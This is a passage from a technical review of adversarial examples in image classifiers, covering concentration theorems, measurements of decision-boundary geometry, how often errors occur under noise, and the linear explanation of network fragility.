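The other classes' regions fill more than half of the cube, so expanding them by ε covers nearly all of it. Because the class's density is limited, little of the class's probability can lie in the small part that is left. For example, if each of ten classes is spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, the density limit U is 10. At least 93% of each class is within a distance of 1 from a point that the classifier assigns to another class, and at least 99.9% is within 1.5.

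The bound covers every way of dividing the cube into classes, including the correct one. If photographs met the assumption with a moderate U, nearly every photograph would therefore be a small step away from a picture with a different true label. A classifier that changed its label after such a step would be correct, because the subject of the picture would have changed.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) made a more realistic assumption about images, that a smooth function generates them from a list of Gaussian random numbers, as some image generators do. The Gaussian inequality then shows that a small change to these numbers is enough to reach another class, and because the function is smooth, the image also changes only slightly. They also estimated how smooth existing generators were. However, these limits apply to generated pictures, which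 may be distributed differently from real ones.

### Measuring concentration in real images

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the concentration assumption on real image datasets. They looked for a set that contains at least a share α of the images and gains as few images as possible when expanded to include everything within distance ε. If the expansion raises the set's share from 5% to 10%, for example, concentration alone does not imply that every classifier with a 5% error rate is vulnerable on more than 10% of images.

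Nobody knows the distribution of photographs or can search through all possible sets, so the researchers counted sample images and considered only simple shapes. For the L-infinity norm, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, put a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. For the L2 norm, they used a union of balls. They chose each set on training images and measured it on test images. When they tried sets defined by a neural network, the two measurements differed widely. With the simple shapes, the best set's measured expansion converges to the true value as the number of shapes and the number of samples grow together, but the search might not find that set.

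In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) replaced the boxes with a single half-space. An expanded half-space is still a half-space, so counting the images inside it is easy. The search tries directions in which the images vary widely and places the flat boundary so that a share α of the images falls beyond it. If the images are widely spread in that direction, few lie just short of the boundary, so moving it by ε adds few images to the half-space.

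On artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, a set with half of the probability is known to grow to at least 84.13% when it expands by one standard deviation in the L-infinity norm. The half-space search found a set that grew to 84.18%, while the box search found none that stayed below 100%. For a set with 5% of the probability, the known minimum is 25.95%. The half-space search reached 26.37% and the box search 89.75%. The 2019 estimates had thus made the data look far more concentrated than they were.

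The table gives the share of errors before and after the expansion. For the trained models, the second figure is the share of images on which an attack succeeded, so robust accuracy is 100% minus that figure.

| Images and budget | Boxes or balls (2019) | Half-space (2021) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.25% → 1.75% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | not reported | 1.00% → 20.00% |
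| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 5.22% → 6.28% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

Madry and colleagues (2018) trained the two L-infinity models adversarially, and Schott and colleagues (2019) built the L2 model. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained MNIST network was close to the best possible, since 10.70% is not far above 8.28%. The half-space estimate of 1.75% overturned that conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the half-space starts from a lower error rate than the trained network, so their final figures are not directly comparable. But expansion raises the half-space's error by only about one percentage point, while the attack raises the network's by 40. Later networks do better, but this one was among the most robust of its time.

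Attacks can miss errors, so the true gap may be larger. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' fragility on these images. Gilmer and colleagues had already found a half-space that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. The small networks of 2013, with test errors of about 1.5%, failed after L2 changes of less than 2.

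These results are consistent with the earlier finding that networks come close to the Gaussian limit on noisy copies of an image. Noise spreads the copies equally in every direction, whereas natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, so a network could keep its errors away from most natural images.

Even so, there may be no practical way to train a classifier that errs only on a well-placed error set, because it would have to label every input outside the set correctly. The search also ignores labels, so it may place the errors on images that no sensible classifier would get wrong. *Incorporating Label Uncertainty in Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang and Evans, 2022) raised this objection and adapted the search to favour images with uncertain labels, where real classifiers make a disproportionate share of their mistakes. Restricting the choice of error sets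 can only raise the estimated minimum vulnerability, so the unrestricted search gives an optimistic estimate of how robust a realistic classifier could be.

### Classes that occupy almost no volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked instead what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They scaled the inputs to lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 and let the attacker move each input by an L2 distance of at most ε. Suppose some classifier is correct under every allowed change on all but a share δ of inputs. Then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability inside a set whose volume is at most C e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

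An input is safe from an attacker only if it lies more than ε inside the edge of its class's region. In high dimensions, very little of a region's volume is that far inside. Removing an outer layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volumes of expanded shapes, extends this to regions of any shape. For a class to be robustly classified, almost all of its inputs must therefore lie in the tiny volume that remains.

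Pal and colleagues call this property concentration, but it is nearly the opposite of the property in the inevitability theorems. *It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) of how data affect robustness, uses the word for how quickly the share of errors grows when a region expands. High concentration in that sense makes robustness impossible. Robustness requires concentration in Pal and colleagues' sense, which means that a class takes up very little space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* avoids the clash by calling such classes localised.

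A localised class can have an enormous density because its probability is concentrated in a tiny volume. This also makes U enormous in the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, so the bound may fall below zero and rule out nothing.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if each class is localised in a small set and the sets for different classes are far enough apart. Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could share the same small volume. The classifier can assign everything within ε of a class's set to that class. These enlarged sets don't overlap if the originals are more than 2ε apart. Where some are closer, the classifier loses robust accuracy only in proportion to the probability in the overlap.

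They gave an example on a high-dimensional sphere. One class lies within 0.1 radians of a pole, with all angles up to 0.1 equally likely, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. Nearly all of the second class is close to the equator. A flat cut through the sphere at 0.1 radians from the pole separates the two classes perfectly. An attacker who can move a point by 0.01 can change the answer for a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues has a version for spheres, but it gives no useful limit here because the density of the first class grows without bound toward the pole.

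Establishing whether photographs have both properties is harder. Pal and colleagues suggested that the classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may be localised, partly because people recognise such images robustly. Their theorem proves that a robust classifier exists when the classes are separated, but it does not provide a general way to train one. Xiong and colleagues also note that researchers have no standard way to measure the separation between classes in real data.

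### What happens when the resolution rises

Most of these measurements used small images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, from June 2026, varied the dimension while keeping the content the same. Goradel and colleagues used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seeds, food photographs covering 30 dishes, and pictures made by ten AI image generators, where the task was to identify the generator. They shrank every picture to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks in total, using four network designs for each task and resolution and training each design in four ways: normally, adversarially, and with two kinds of preprocessing meant to remove an attacker's changes.

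They first estimated how localised each class was, at resolutions from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96. They fitted a box around the images of a class, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary, and computed its volume in the form e^(−λn). The average λ for the seed classes rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the geometric mean of the box's sides shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05. These values are rough because the calculation needs more images than dimensions. A 96 × 96 picture has 27,648 values, so the researchers had to make at least 30,000 pictures for each class by flipping, rotating, cropping or otherwise altering images. An increase in λ is still plausible, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises.

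With λ at 0.80, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is informative only when the mean squared change per pixel value is above roughly 0.25, which is enough to turn any picture uniform grey. The attacks in the study needed mean squared changes thousands of times smaller, so the theorem can't explain why they succeeded.

Higher resolution nevertheless made the attacks easier in one sense. The table shows how large a change was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. The L2 lengths are calculated from the mean squared changes.

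| Task | Mean squared change at 64 × 64 | At 400 × 400 | L2 length at 64 × 64 | At 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change per pixel value fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generators, but the L2 length of the change rose in all three tasks. Enlarging a picture and the change to it from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 would multiply the L2 length by 6.25 and leave the mean squared change the same. The measured lengths grew only 1.3 to 2.7 times, so errors moved closer relative to the distances between pictures. The evenly filled cube would give a more extreme result, because the L2 length would stay fixed and the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39.

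This experiment shows that trained networks become more fragile per pixel as resolution rises, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The networks had the same number of training images at every resolution, and many of the studies Xiong and colleagues surveyed found that robust training needs more examples when inputs have more dimensions. Goradel and colleagues left open whether the effect comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the networks.

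They also studied targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong answer. For data that fill the cube, they proved that the extra change needed to get a chosen answer becomes negligible as the dimension grows. The proof resembles the two-step argument for the cube. If the target class occupies at least a fixed share of the cube, expanding its region to half of the cube takes a distance that does not grow with the number of dimensions. In the experiments, targeting a particular answer raised the required mean squared change by a factor of 3.8 for seeds at 64 × 64 and 2.3 at 400 × 400. For food the factor fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but for the generators it rose from 3.5 to 3.9. Real pictures don't meet this theorem's assumption about density either, so the results partly agree with the theorem but don't confirm its explanation.

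All of these figures depend on a chosen budget or success rate. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, published in October, analysed how the share of vulnerable inputs grows as the budget rises. He treated the data as lying on a surface with m dimensions. Under regularity assumptions, he showed that a small increase t in the budget makes an additional share of inputs vulnerable that is roughly proportional to t^γ, with

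γ = (m − d)/β.

Here d is the number of directions along the surface in which the distance to the boundary does not change at first, and β describes how steeply it rises in the remaining directions. In the ordinary case, d is m − 1 and β is 1, so γ is 1 and doubling a small increase in the budget doubles the number of newly vulnerable inputs. If γ is 3, doubling the increase makes eight times as many inputs newly vulnerable. So two classifiers with the same robust accuracy at one budget can differ at a slightly larger one. The theory also distinguishes whether a nearby error exists from whether an attack can find it. Huang did not measure any of these quantities on real images, so his theory does not settle whether a robust classifier is possible for photographs.

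### People as an example of a robust classifier

Pal and colleagues point to human vision as evidence that robust classification of natural images is possible. A change of small L2 length rarely alters how a person labels a photograph. The inevitability theorems apply to any rule that assigns labels to images, including a person's, so if photographs met the assumptions closely enough to guarantee imperceptible attacks, people would be vulnerable to such attacks too.

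One difficulty with this argument is that human judgement usually defines the true label, so people cannot be wrong about a picture in the usual sense. But we can still ask whether their answer changes when the picture changes slightly. A second difficulty is that nobody can attack a person as thoroughly as a network. Attacks on networks usually compute how each pixel affects the output, and no one can do this for a brain. Human vision could also have errors that a random search would never find.

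Image changes designed to fool networks can also influence people somewhat. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second and found that the changes affected their choices. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, found that such changes also biased people's choices when they compared pictures without a short time limit. A bias in a hurried or forced choice is much weaker than the confident mislabelling seen in networks. These experiments show that human vision is not perfectly robust, but they give no reason to think that almost every photograph has a close neighbour that people would misclassify.

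## How often do adversarial inputs occur?

How often adversarial inputs occur depends on the reference distribution, and the differences can be enormous even when the error set stays the same.

### One error set, several frequencies

In the earlier example, a correctly classified image with 3,072 pixel values lies 0.23 from a flat boundary. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54, but by the half-space formula it moves the image across this boundary only about 1% of the time.

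For noise with a typical length of 0.5, σ is 0.5/√3072 = 0.0090. The boundary is then 0.23/0.0090, or about 25.5, standard deviations away, and the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−25.5). For large t, Φ(−t) is close to e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). With t = 25.5, the numerator is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴² and the denominator is about 64, so the probability is about 10⁻¹⁴³.

An attacker who moves the image slightly more than 0.23 straight towards the boundary always causes an error, even though that step is less than half as long as the noise that almost never causes one.

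Two kinds of noise with the same typical length can cause errors at very different rates. If every noisy copy lay exactly 0.5 from the image, in a random direction, the probability of an error would be about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Gaussian noise with a typical length of 0.5 causes errors much more often because its length varies slightly, and most of the copies that cross the boundary are about 0.55 from the image.

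### How far an adversarial region extends

Szegedy and colleagues imagined adversarial inputs as low-probability pockets. If such a pocket were tiny, a little random noise would usually move an adversarial image out of it. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested this on two digit classifiers, one linear and one convolutional, and on OverFeat, a network for ImageNet photographs. They made 125 adversarial images for each classifier. At each noise level, they added noise to every image 100 times and recorded the new labels. The noise's variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the attacker's change.

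The wrong labels disappeared completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the change that had produced them, so adversarial images are not isolated points. This was especially clear for OverFeat.

The experiment gives only a weak lower bound on the size of the regions. Suppose an attack of length L ends at a distance δ beyond a flat boundary. Noise as long as the attack has a standard deviation of only L/√n in any one direction, so a noisy copy keeps the wrong label with probability Φ(√n δ/L). For a digit with 784 pixels, 99.7% of the copies stay wrong if the attack overshoots the boundary by a tenth of L. For OverFeat, which takes 146,523 input values, 99.99% stay wrong with an overshoot of just 1%. The experiment therefore shows only that the region is at least a few times thicker than L/√n, and for OverFeat L/√n is less than 0.3% of the attack's length.

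Stronger noise is more informative because, if the only boundary were flat, at least half of the noisy copies would stay wrong however strong the noise became. For the two networks, strong noise removed the wrong label from most images, so the region for a particular wrong label must end somewhere. The linear digit classifier, whose boundaries are flat, kept the wrong label on a larger share of images than the convolutional one.

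The correctly classified originals tolerated more noise than the adversarial images, as one would expect, since an attack that searches for a small change stops soon after crossing the boundary. Noise tolerance also varied widely between images. For OverFeat, usually either nearly all of an image's 100 noisy copies kept its label or nearly none did.

### How many directions lead to an error

Another way to measure an adversarial region is to count the mutually perpendicular directions in which an error lies within the budget. If the boundary is flat and d away at its nearest point, a step of length ε reaches it only by moving at least d straight toward it, which is a fraction d/ε of the step's length. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these fractions add up to at most 1 over any set of perpendicular directions, so at most (ε/d)² of the directions can reach the boundary within ε. With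 d = 0.23, a budget of 0.5 allows at most four such directions, and a budget of 5 allows at most 472.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues used a version of this result to construct many adversarial directions from a network's gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest. They used MNIST and allowed changes with an L2 length of up to 5, about three times the size of those that fooled the small networks of 2013. For a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 directions per digit image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. An average of 24.87 of these directions also fooled a deeper network. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the original network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. For a convolutional network, they found an average of 15.18 directions,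 of which 2.24 also fooled another convolutional network.

If the boundary is flat, at most half of all directions in a subspace lead to an error, because if a step in one direction moves towards the boundary, a step in the opposite direction moves away from it. A success rate of 99% therefore requires either a boundary that curves around the digit or combinations that mostly add the directions instead of subtracting them.

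In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in these counts. Tramèr and colleagues had clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1 after constructing the directions, which changes the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction for 100 digits, no two directions were exactly perpendicular. The success rates still hold for the altered digits, but 44 and 25 are not reliable counts of dimensions.

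Paiton and colleagues kept their search within the pixel limits. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the nearest error, then repeatedly looked for the nearest error in a direction perpendicular to all earlier ones. They stopped at 50 directions to limit the computation, and found all 50 for every image.

The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which a change of the stated length was enough to cause an error. It compares an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. The counts follow from the accuracies the paper reports for the first ten directions.

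| L2 length of the change | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the tenth direction is almost as likely to cause an error as the first once the change reaches a length of 0.25. A single flat boundary is unlikely to produce these figures. If ten perpendicular directions reach a flat boundary within 0.25, the boundary is at most 0.25/√10, or 0.079, away. But for at least 43 of the images, the tenth direction led to an error within 0.25 even though the search for the nearest error had found none within 0.1. Unless that search missed much closer errors, the boundary must bend around these images, or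 the boundaries of several classes must surround them. Paiton and colleagues found evidence of both: at every point they examined, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others, and the errors around an image could belong to different classes.

They also examined the space between the directions. In subspaces of up to 50 dimensions, they drew 100 random directions and measured the distance to the boundary along each. As the number of dimensions increased, the distance grew smoothly but more slowly. They concluded that the boundary is close to natural images throughout large, continuous subspaces, which contradicts the idea that errors are isolated.

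However, the short distances describe only the random directions that reached the boundary before leaving the permitted pixel range. For the ordinary network, at least 40% of the directions did so, which means that in some subspaces up to 60% may lead to no error within the range.

For over 95% of 500 MNIST test digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. In six-dimensional subspaces around the digits, about 90% of random directions left the permitted range before reaching the ordinary network's boundary. Most of the errors lay in thin regions between the boundary and the edge of the range. The digits, which Szegedy and colleagues used for most of their experiments, therefore fit the idea of pockets better than the CIFAR-10 photographs do.

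### Attacks in randomly chosen directions

Paiton and colleagues chose directions in which errors were close. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) chose directions at random instead. They picked a random subset of each image's pixel values and let PGD, the attack that takes many small steps, change only those values. They tested 10,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50, a widely used network. The attack became much less successful only when it could change fewer than about a tenth of the values.

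That threshold depends on the budget. Godfrey and colleagues found that an attack's success depends almost entirely on one number, which is ε × s for the L-infinity norm and ε × √s for the L2 norm, where ε is the budget and s is the share of values the attack can change. An attacker who can change only 1% of the values needs an L-infinity budget 100 times as large, or an L2 budget 10 times as large, to succeed as often as one who can change them all. The same relationships held for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

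The rules follow from treating the network as linear near the image, so that the effect of a small change is a weighted sum of the changes to the pixel values. With an L-infinity budget of ε, each value contributes at most ε times the size of its weight, so changing a random 1% of the values can produce about 1% of the full effect. With an L2 budget of ε, the largest possible effect is ε times the L2 norm of the weights on the values that can be changed. A random 1% of the weights has about a tenth of the full norm, so changing only those values can produce about a tenth of the full effect.

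The L2 rule also shows how attacks and random noise are related. If the nearest error is 0.23 away in 3,072 dimensions, it is typically about 0.73 away in a random subspace with 307 dimensions, 2.3 away with 31 dimensions, and 12.7 away along a single random line. Adding noise is like trying one such line, while an unrestricted attack can combine all 3,072 dimensions. The subspaces in this study were random, so an attacker who chooses a suitable subspace can find a closer error with the same number of dimensions.

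### How many images have an error nearby

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, took natural test images as the reference distribution and counted those for which an attack with budget ε succeeds. They subtracted a network's accuracy under attack from its ordinary accuracy and called the difference the adversarial error. For small budgets, it grew approximately as

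adversarial error = Aε^B,

where A depends on the network and B was between 0.9 and 1.3 for the usual attacks. Doubling a small budget therefore roughly doubles the number of images that fail. This pattern held for linear classifiers, small networks and the best ImageNet networks of the time. It even held for a network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels, when Cubuk and colleagues attacked its training images.

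On ImageNet, adversarial perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 on the 256-step pixel scale reduced the accuracy of every network in the study by 10 to 25 percentage points. An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store changes that small.

Cubuk and colleagues explained this pattern by the gap between the network's highest and second-highest raw class scores. A small attack narrows the gap roughly in proportion to ε, and the network misclassifies the image once the gap closes. The number of failures at small ε therefore depends on how many images start with a small gap. Across all the networks and datasets they tested, the gaps were spread roughly evenly near zero, so about twice as many images had a gap below 0.2 as below 0.1. They also showed mathematically that the gap between the top two scores is spread in the same way when the scores are independent and random.

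The theory assumes that the network has the same average sensitivity to every image. This is a simplification, but the theory's predictions correlated strongly with the smallest successful changes measured on MNIST. B also depends on the type of attack, and it rose to between 1.8 and 2.5 when a one-step attack targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

According to these results, some images are vulnerable at any budget, however small. The first to fail are images on which the network was already uncertain, with nearly equal scores for two classes. At larger budgets the adversarial error levels off, and Cubuk and colleagues suggested that a different mechanism may be responsible there. Score gaps do not explain why images with large gaps also have errors so close to them.

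### Across the whole input space

Nearly all points in the input space look like static, but a network labels them too. Salvatore and colleagues defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs x that the network confidently assigns to c, with p(c | x) > 0.9. They studied how widely this set spreads over the input space.

To sample this set, they started from images whose pixel values were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They changed each image in small steps that raised the probability of class c, resetting any pixel value that left the permitted range, until the probability exceeded 0.9. For ordinary networks, the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

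They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy, using a measure called the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their main directions of variation, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio estimates the dimension of a set of samples. It is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in all 3,072 directions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for natural images.

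Salvatore and colleagues proposed that this difference causes adversarial examples. If the region for a class extends in nearly every direction, it fills so much of the space that any image must be close to it. They illustrated this with ellipsoids placed at random in a 3,072-dimensional cube. As the ellipsoids' dimension rises to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. The model reproduces the trend but not the size of the effect. A squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, whereas an attack on CIFAR-10 with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74.

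A test of the hypothesis used 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and random noise images were farther from them. Natural images were slightly closer than noise images to the region for trucks, but their distance also increased with robustness. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of natural images. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest ratios produced samples that people could recognise. These included horses, dogs and deer, with ratios between 80 and 140.

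The correlation does not show that the high dimension causes the fragility. The participation ratio measures how the samples vary, not the volume of the region. Because the network's probabilities are continuous, such a region strictly has all 3,072 dimensions in both robust and fragile networks. A region can also extend in every direction and still be extremely improbable, like the half-space that contains only a fraction of 10⁻¹⁴³ of the noisy copies.

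The sampling method may also raise the measured dimension. The random starting images vary almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a short move is enough to reach the region, the samples keep nearly all of this variation, whatever the region's shape. In the comparison of the 18 networks, the moves were shortest for the networks with the highest measured dimensions. The short distances could therefore be a cause of the high participation ratios rather than a result of them.

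An experiment with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, has the same two possible explanations. Salvatore and colleagues found that the region for a string of meaningless letters had almost the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". CLIP's regions may really fill the space regardless of what the text means, or the samples may have kept the variation of the starting noise in both cases.

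Nobody trained any of the 18 networks specifically to lower the dimension of its perceptual manifolds. Adversarial training could both move the regions away from images and make them more structured, without one effect causing the other. A better test would change the dimension while keeping the rest of the training the same.

The study found that a small change to a typical noise image can make an ordinary network confidently assign it to almost any class. Inputs drawn from uniform noise are therefore normally close to one that gets a confident wrong answer. The altered images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because noise has no correct label.

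### Among natural photographs

In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) asked why adversarial changes do not often occur in naturally generated data, and knew of no verifiable answer. They pointed out that no machine-learning method could work if most inputs were adversarial.

Unmodified photographs can also fool accurate networks. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks et al., 2019) presents 7,500 such photographs, selected by discarding every candidate that a particular network classified correctly. Another network of the time classified only about 2% of them correctly. Because of how they were selected, they don't show how common such photographs are. They are ordinary test errors on difficult pictures, and may have no near-copy that the network classifies correctly. Later models do much better on them. CLIP had a reported accuracy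 of 77% in 2021, although small, deliberately chosen changes to an image still fool it.

Camera noise could in principle produce an attacker's change by accident. Suppose the noise is independent at every pixel value, with a standard deviation of 1/255, or one step on the 256-step scale. If an image has a flat boundary 0.1 away, that distance is 25.5 standard deviations, and the probability of an error is about 10⁻¹⁴³. In the experiment by Paiton and colleagues, the search found no error within 0.1 for 54 of the 100 images, so noise would practically never cause an error on images like these.

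Accidental errors must therefore come from images much closer to the boundary. If the share of images within a small distance t of the boundary is ρt, where ρ is a constant, averaging Φ(−t/σ) over all images gives an error rate of about 0.4ρσ. In the same experiment, 46% of images had an error within 0.1, which suggests a ρ of about 4.6 and an error rate of about 0.7%. The estimate is rough because it treats the boundary as flat and assumes that distances are spread evenly down to zero. Nearly all of these errors would occur in images within 0.01 of the boundary, where a slight disturbance can change the classification, and they would be much like ordinary test errors.

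Real photographs also differ in lighting, focus, framing and compression, each of which changes many pixel values together. These changes may move an image towards the decision boundary much more or much less often than independent noise does, so the estimate does not apply to them.

### What remains of the "rare pockets"

How often adversarial inputs occur depends on the distribution the inputs are drawn from. They are rare under weak random noise, unless the image is already almost on the decision boundary. They are also rare among natural test images, but only in the sense that accurate networks rarely misclassify those images. Under strong noise, errors can make up 1% or more of the noisy copies of an image, and nearly all of an attack's outputs are errors.

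There is less support for the idea that these errors sit in small, isolated pockets. On CIFAR-10, they lie close to an image in dozens of perpendicular directions and often in the space between those directions. On MNIST, many errors do lie in thin regions, but these are thin partly because the permitted pixel range cuts them off.

Adversarial inputs are hard to find by random sampling, but this is also poor evidence that they lie in small pockets. The half-space in the worked example extends without limit, yet random noise of length 0.5 almost never reaches it.

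## Why do trained networks leave mistakes so close to the data?

The concentric spheres task has a simple error-free solution, yet the ReLU network trained on it ended up with errors close to nearly every point. So training may not find a robust solution even when one exists. Researchers have looked for the reason in how networks respond to small input changes, in the data, in the training method and in how networks store what they learn.

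### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues calculated how far a linear classifier's weighted sum of the pixel values can move if none of them changes by more than ε. The most damaging change raises every pixel value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel value with a negative weight by ε, or the reverse. Each pixel value then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and all the contributions have the same sign. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the score changes by

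εmn.

Suppose that ε is 0.01, which is less than three steps on the 256-step scale, and m is 0.1. Changing one pixel value by ε then changes the score by 0.001. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, the total is 0.78 for the 784 pixels of a digit and about 151 for the 150,528 values of a large photograph. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical change is then εm√n, which is 0.028 for the digit and 0.39 for the photograph.

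Neural networks consist largely of nearly linear parts, because these are easier to train. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each flat-sided region of its input space, and designers tune sigmoid networks so that most units stay in the nearly linear middle of their range. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear classifiers to work on networks too. Their one-step attack treats the gradient of the loss as a set of fixed weights. With ε = 0.25, it raised a linear digit classifier's error rate to 99.9%, and it was nearly as successful against the networks described earlier.

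The same reasoning explains why the wrong answers can be so confident. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the right class 4 points higher than the wrong one, which gives the right class a probability of 98%. If each 0.01 increase in ε reduces this difference by 1, the classes are tied at ε = 0.04. At ε = 0.08 the difference is −4, and the wrong class has a probability of 98%. A search for the smallest change that causes an error stops just after 0.04, but an attack with a fixed budget can continue past that point. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture of the digit 4 along the attack direction and plotted the network's ten raw class scores. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε and became more extreme.

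A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves differently. Its units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. The same attack made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in these wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the networks pure Gaussian noise, the ordinary network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of the images, and the RBF network never did. However, RBF units do not recognise a pattern once it has been transformed much, and every deeper network that behaved enough like an RBF network to resist attacks did badly on its own training data.

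Two further results fit the linear explanation. Since random changes mostly cancel, training on random noise should give little protection against this attack. Networks trained with two kinds of noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Different networks should also make similar mistakes if they all resemble the linear classifier for the task. When a network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the network and the RBF classifier. Averaging twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, still left them open to an attack that succeeded on 91.1% of digits.

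Tanay and Griffin objected that the calculation leaves out the growth of the original score. If an image gains more pixels of the same kind, the attacker can change the score by more, but the original score also grows, so their ratio stays the same. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

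They also invented a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and people would also place that picture between the two classes.

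We can reconcile the two sides by working out how far away the boundary is. For a linear classifier, the smallest ε that reaches the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the black-and-white task, every relevant pixel gives the strongest evidence it can, so reaching the boundary requires an ε of 0.5. In the earlier example with line images, the classifier relied on a brightness difference of 0.001 at every pixel, so an ε just above 0.001 was enough. Linearity lets an attacker add up many small effects, but it doesn't explain why a classifier would rely on such weak evidence at each pixel.

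### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed that the decision boundary separates the classes well where the data lie, but tilts so far that it also passes very close to the data. It can tilt this far with almost no increase in test error if it tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary.

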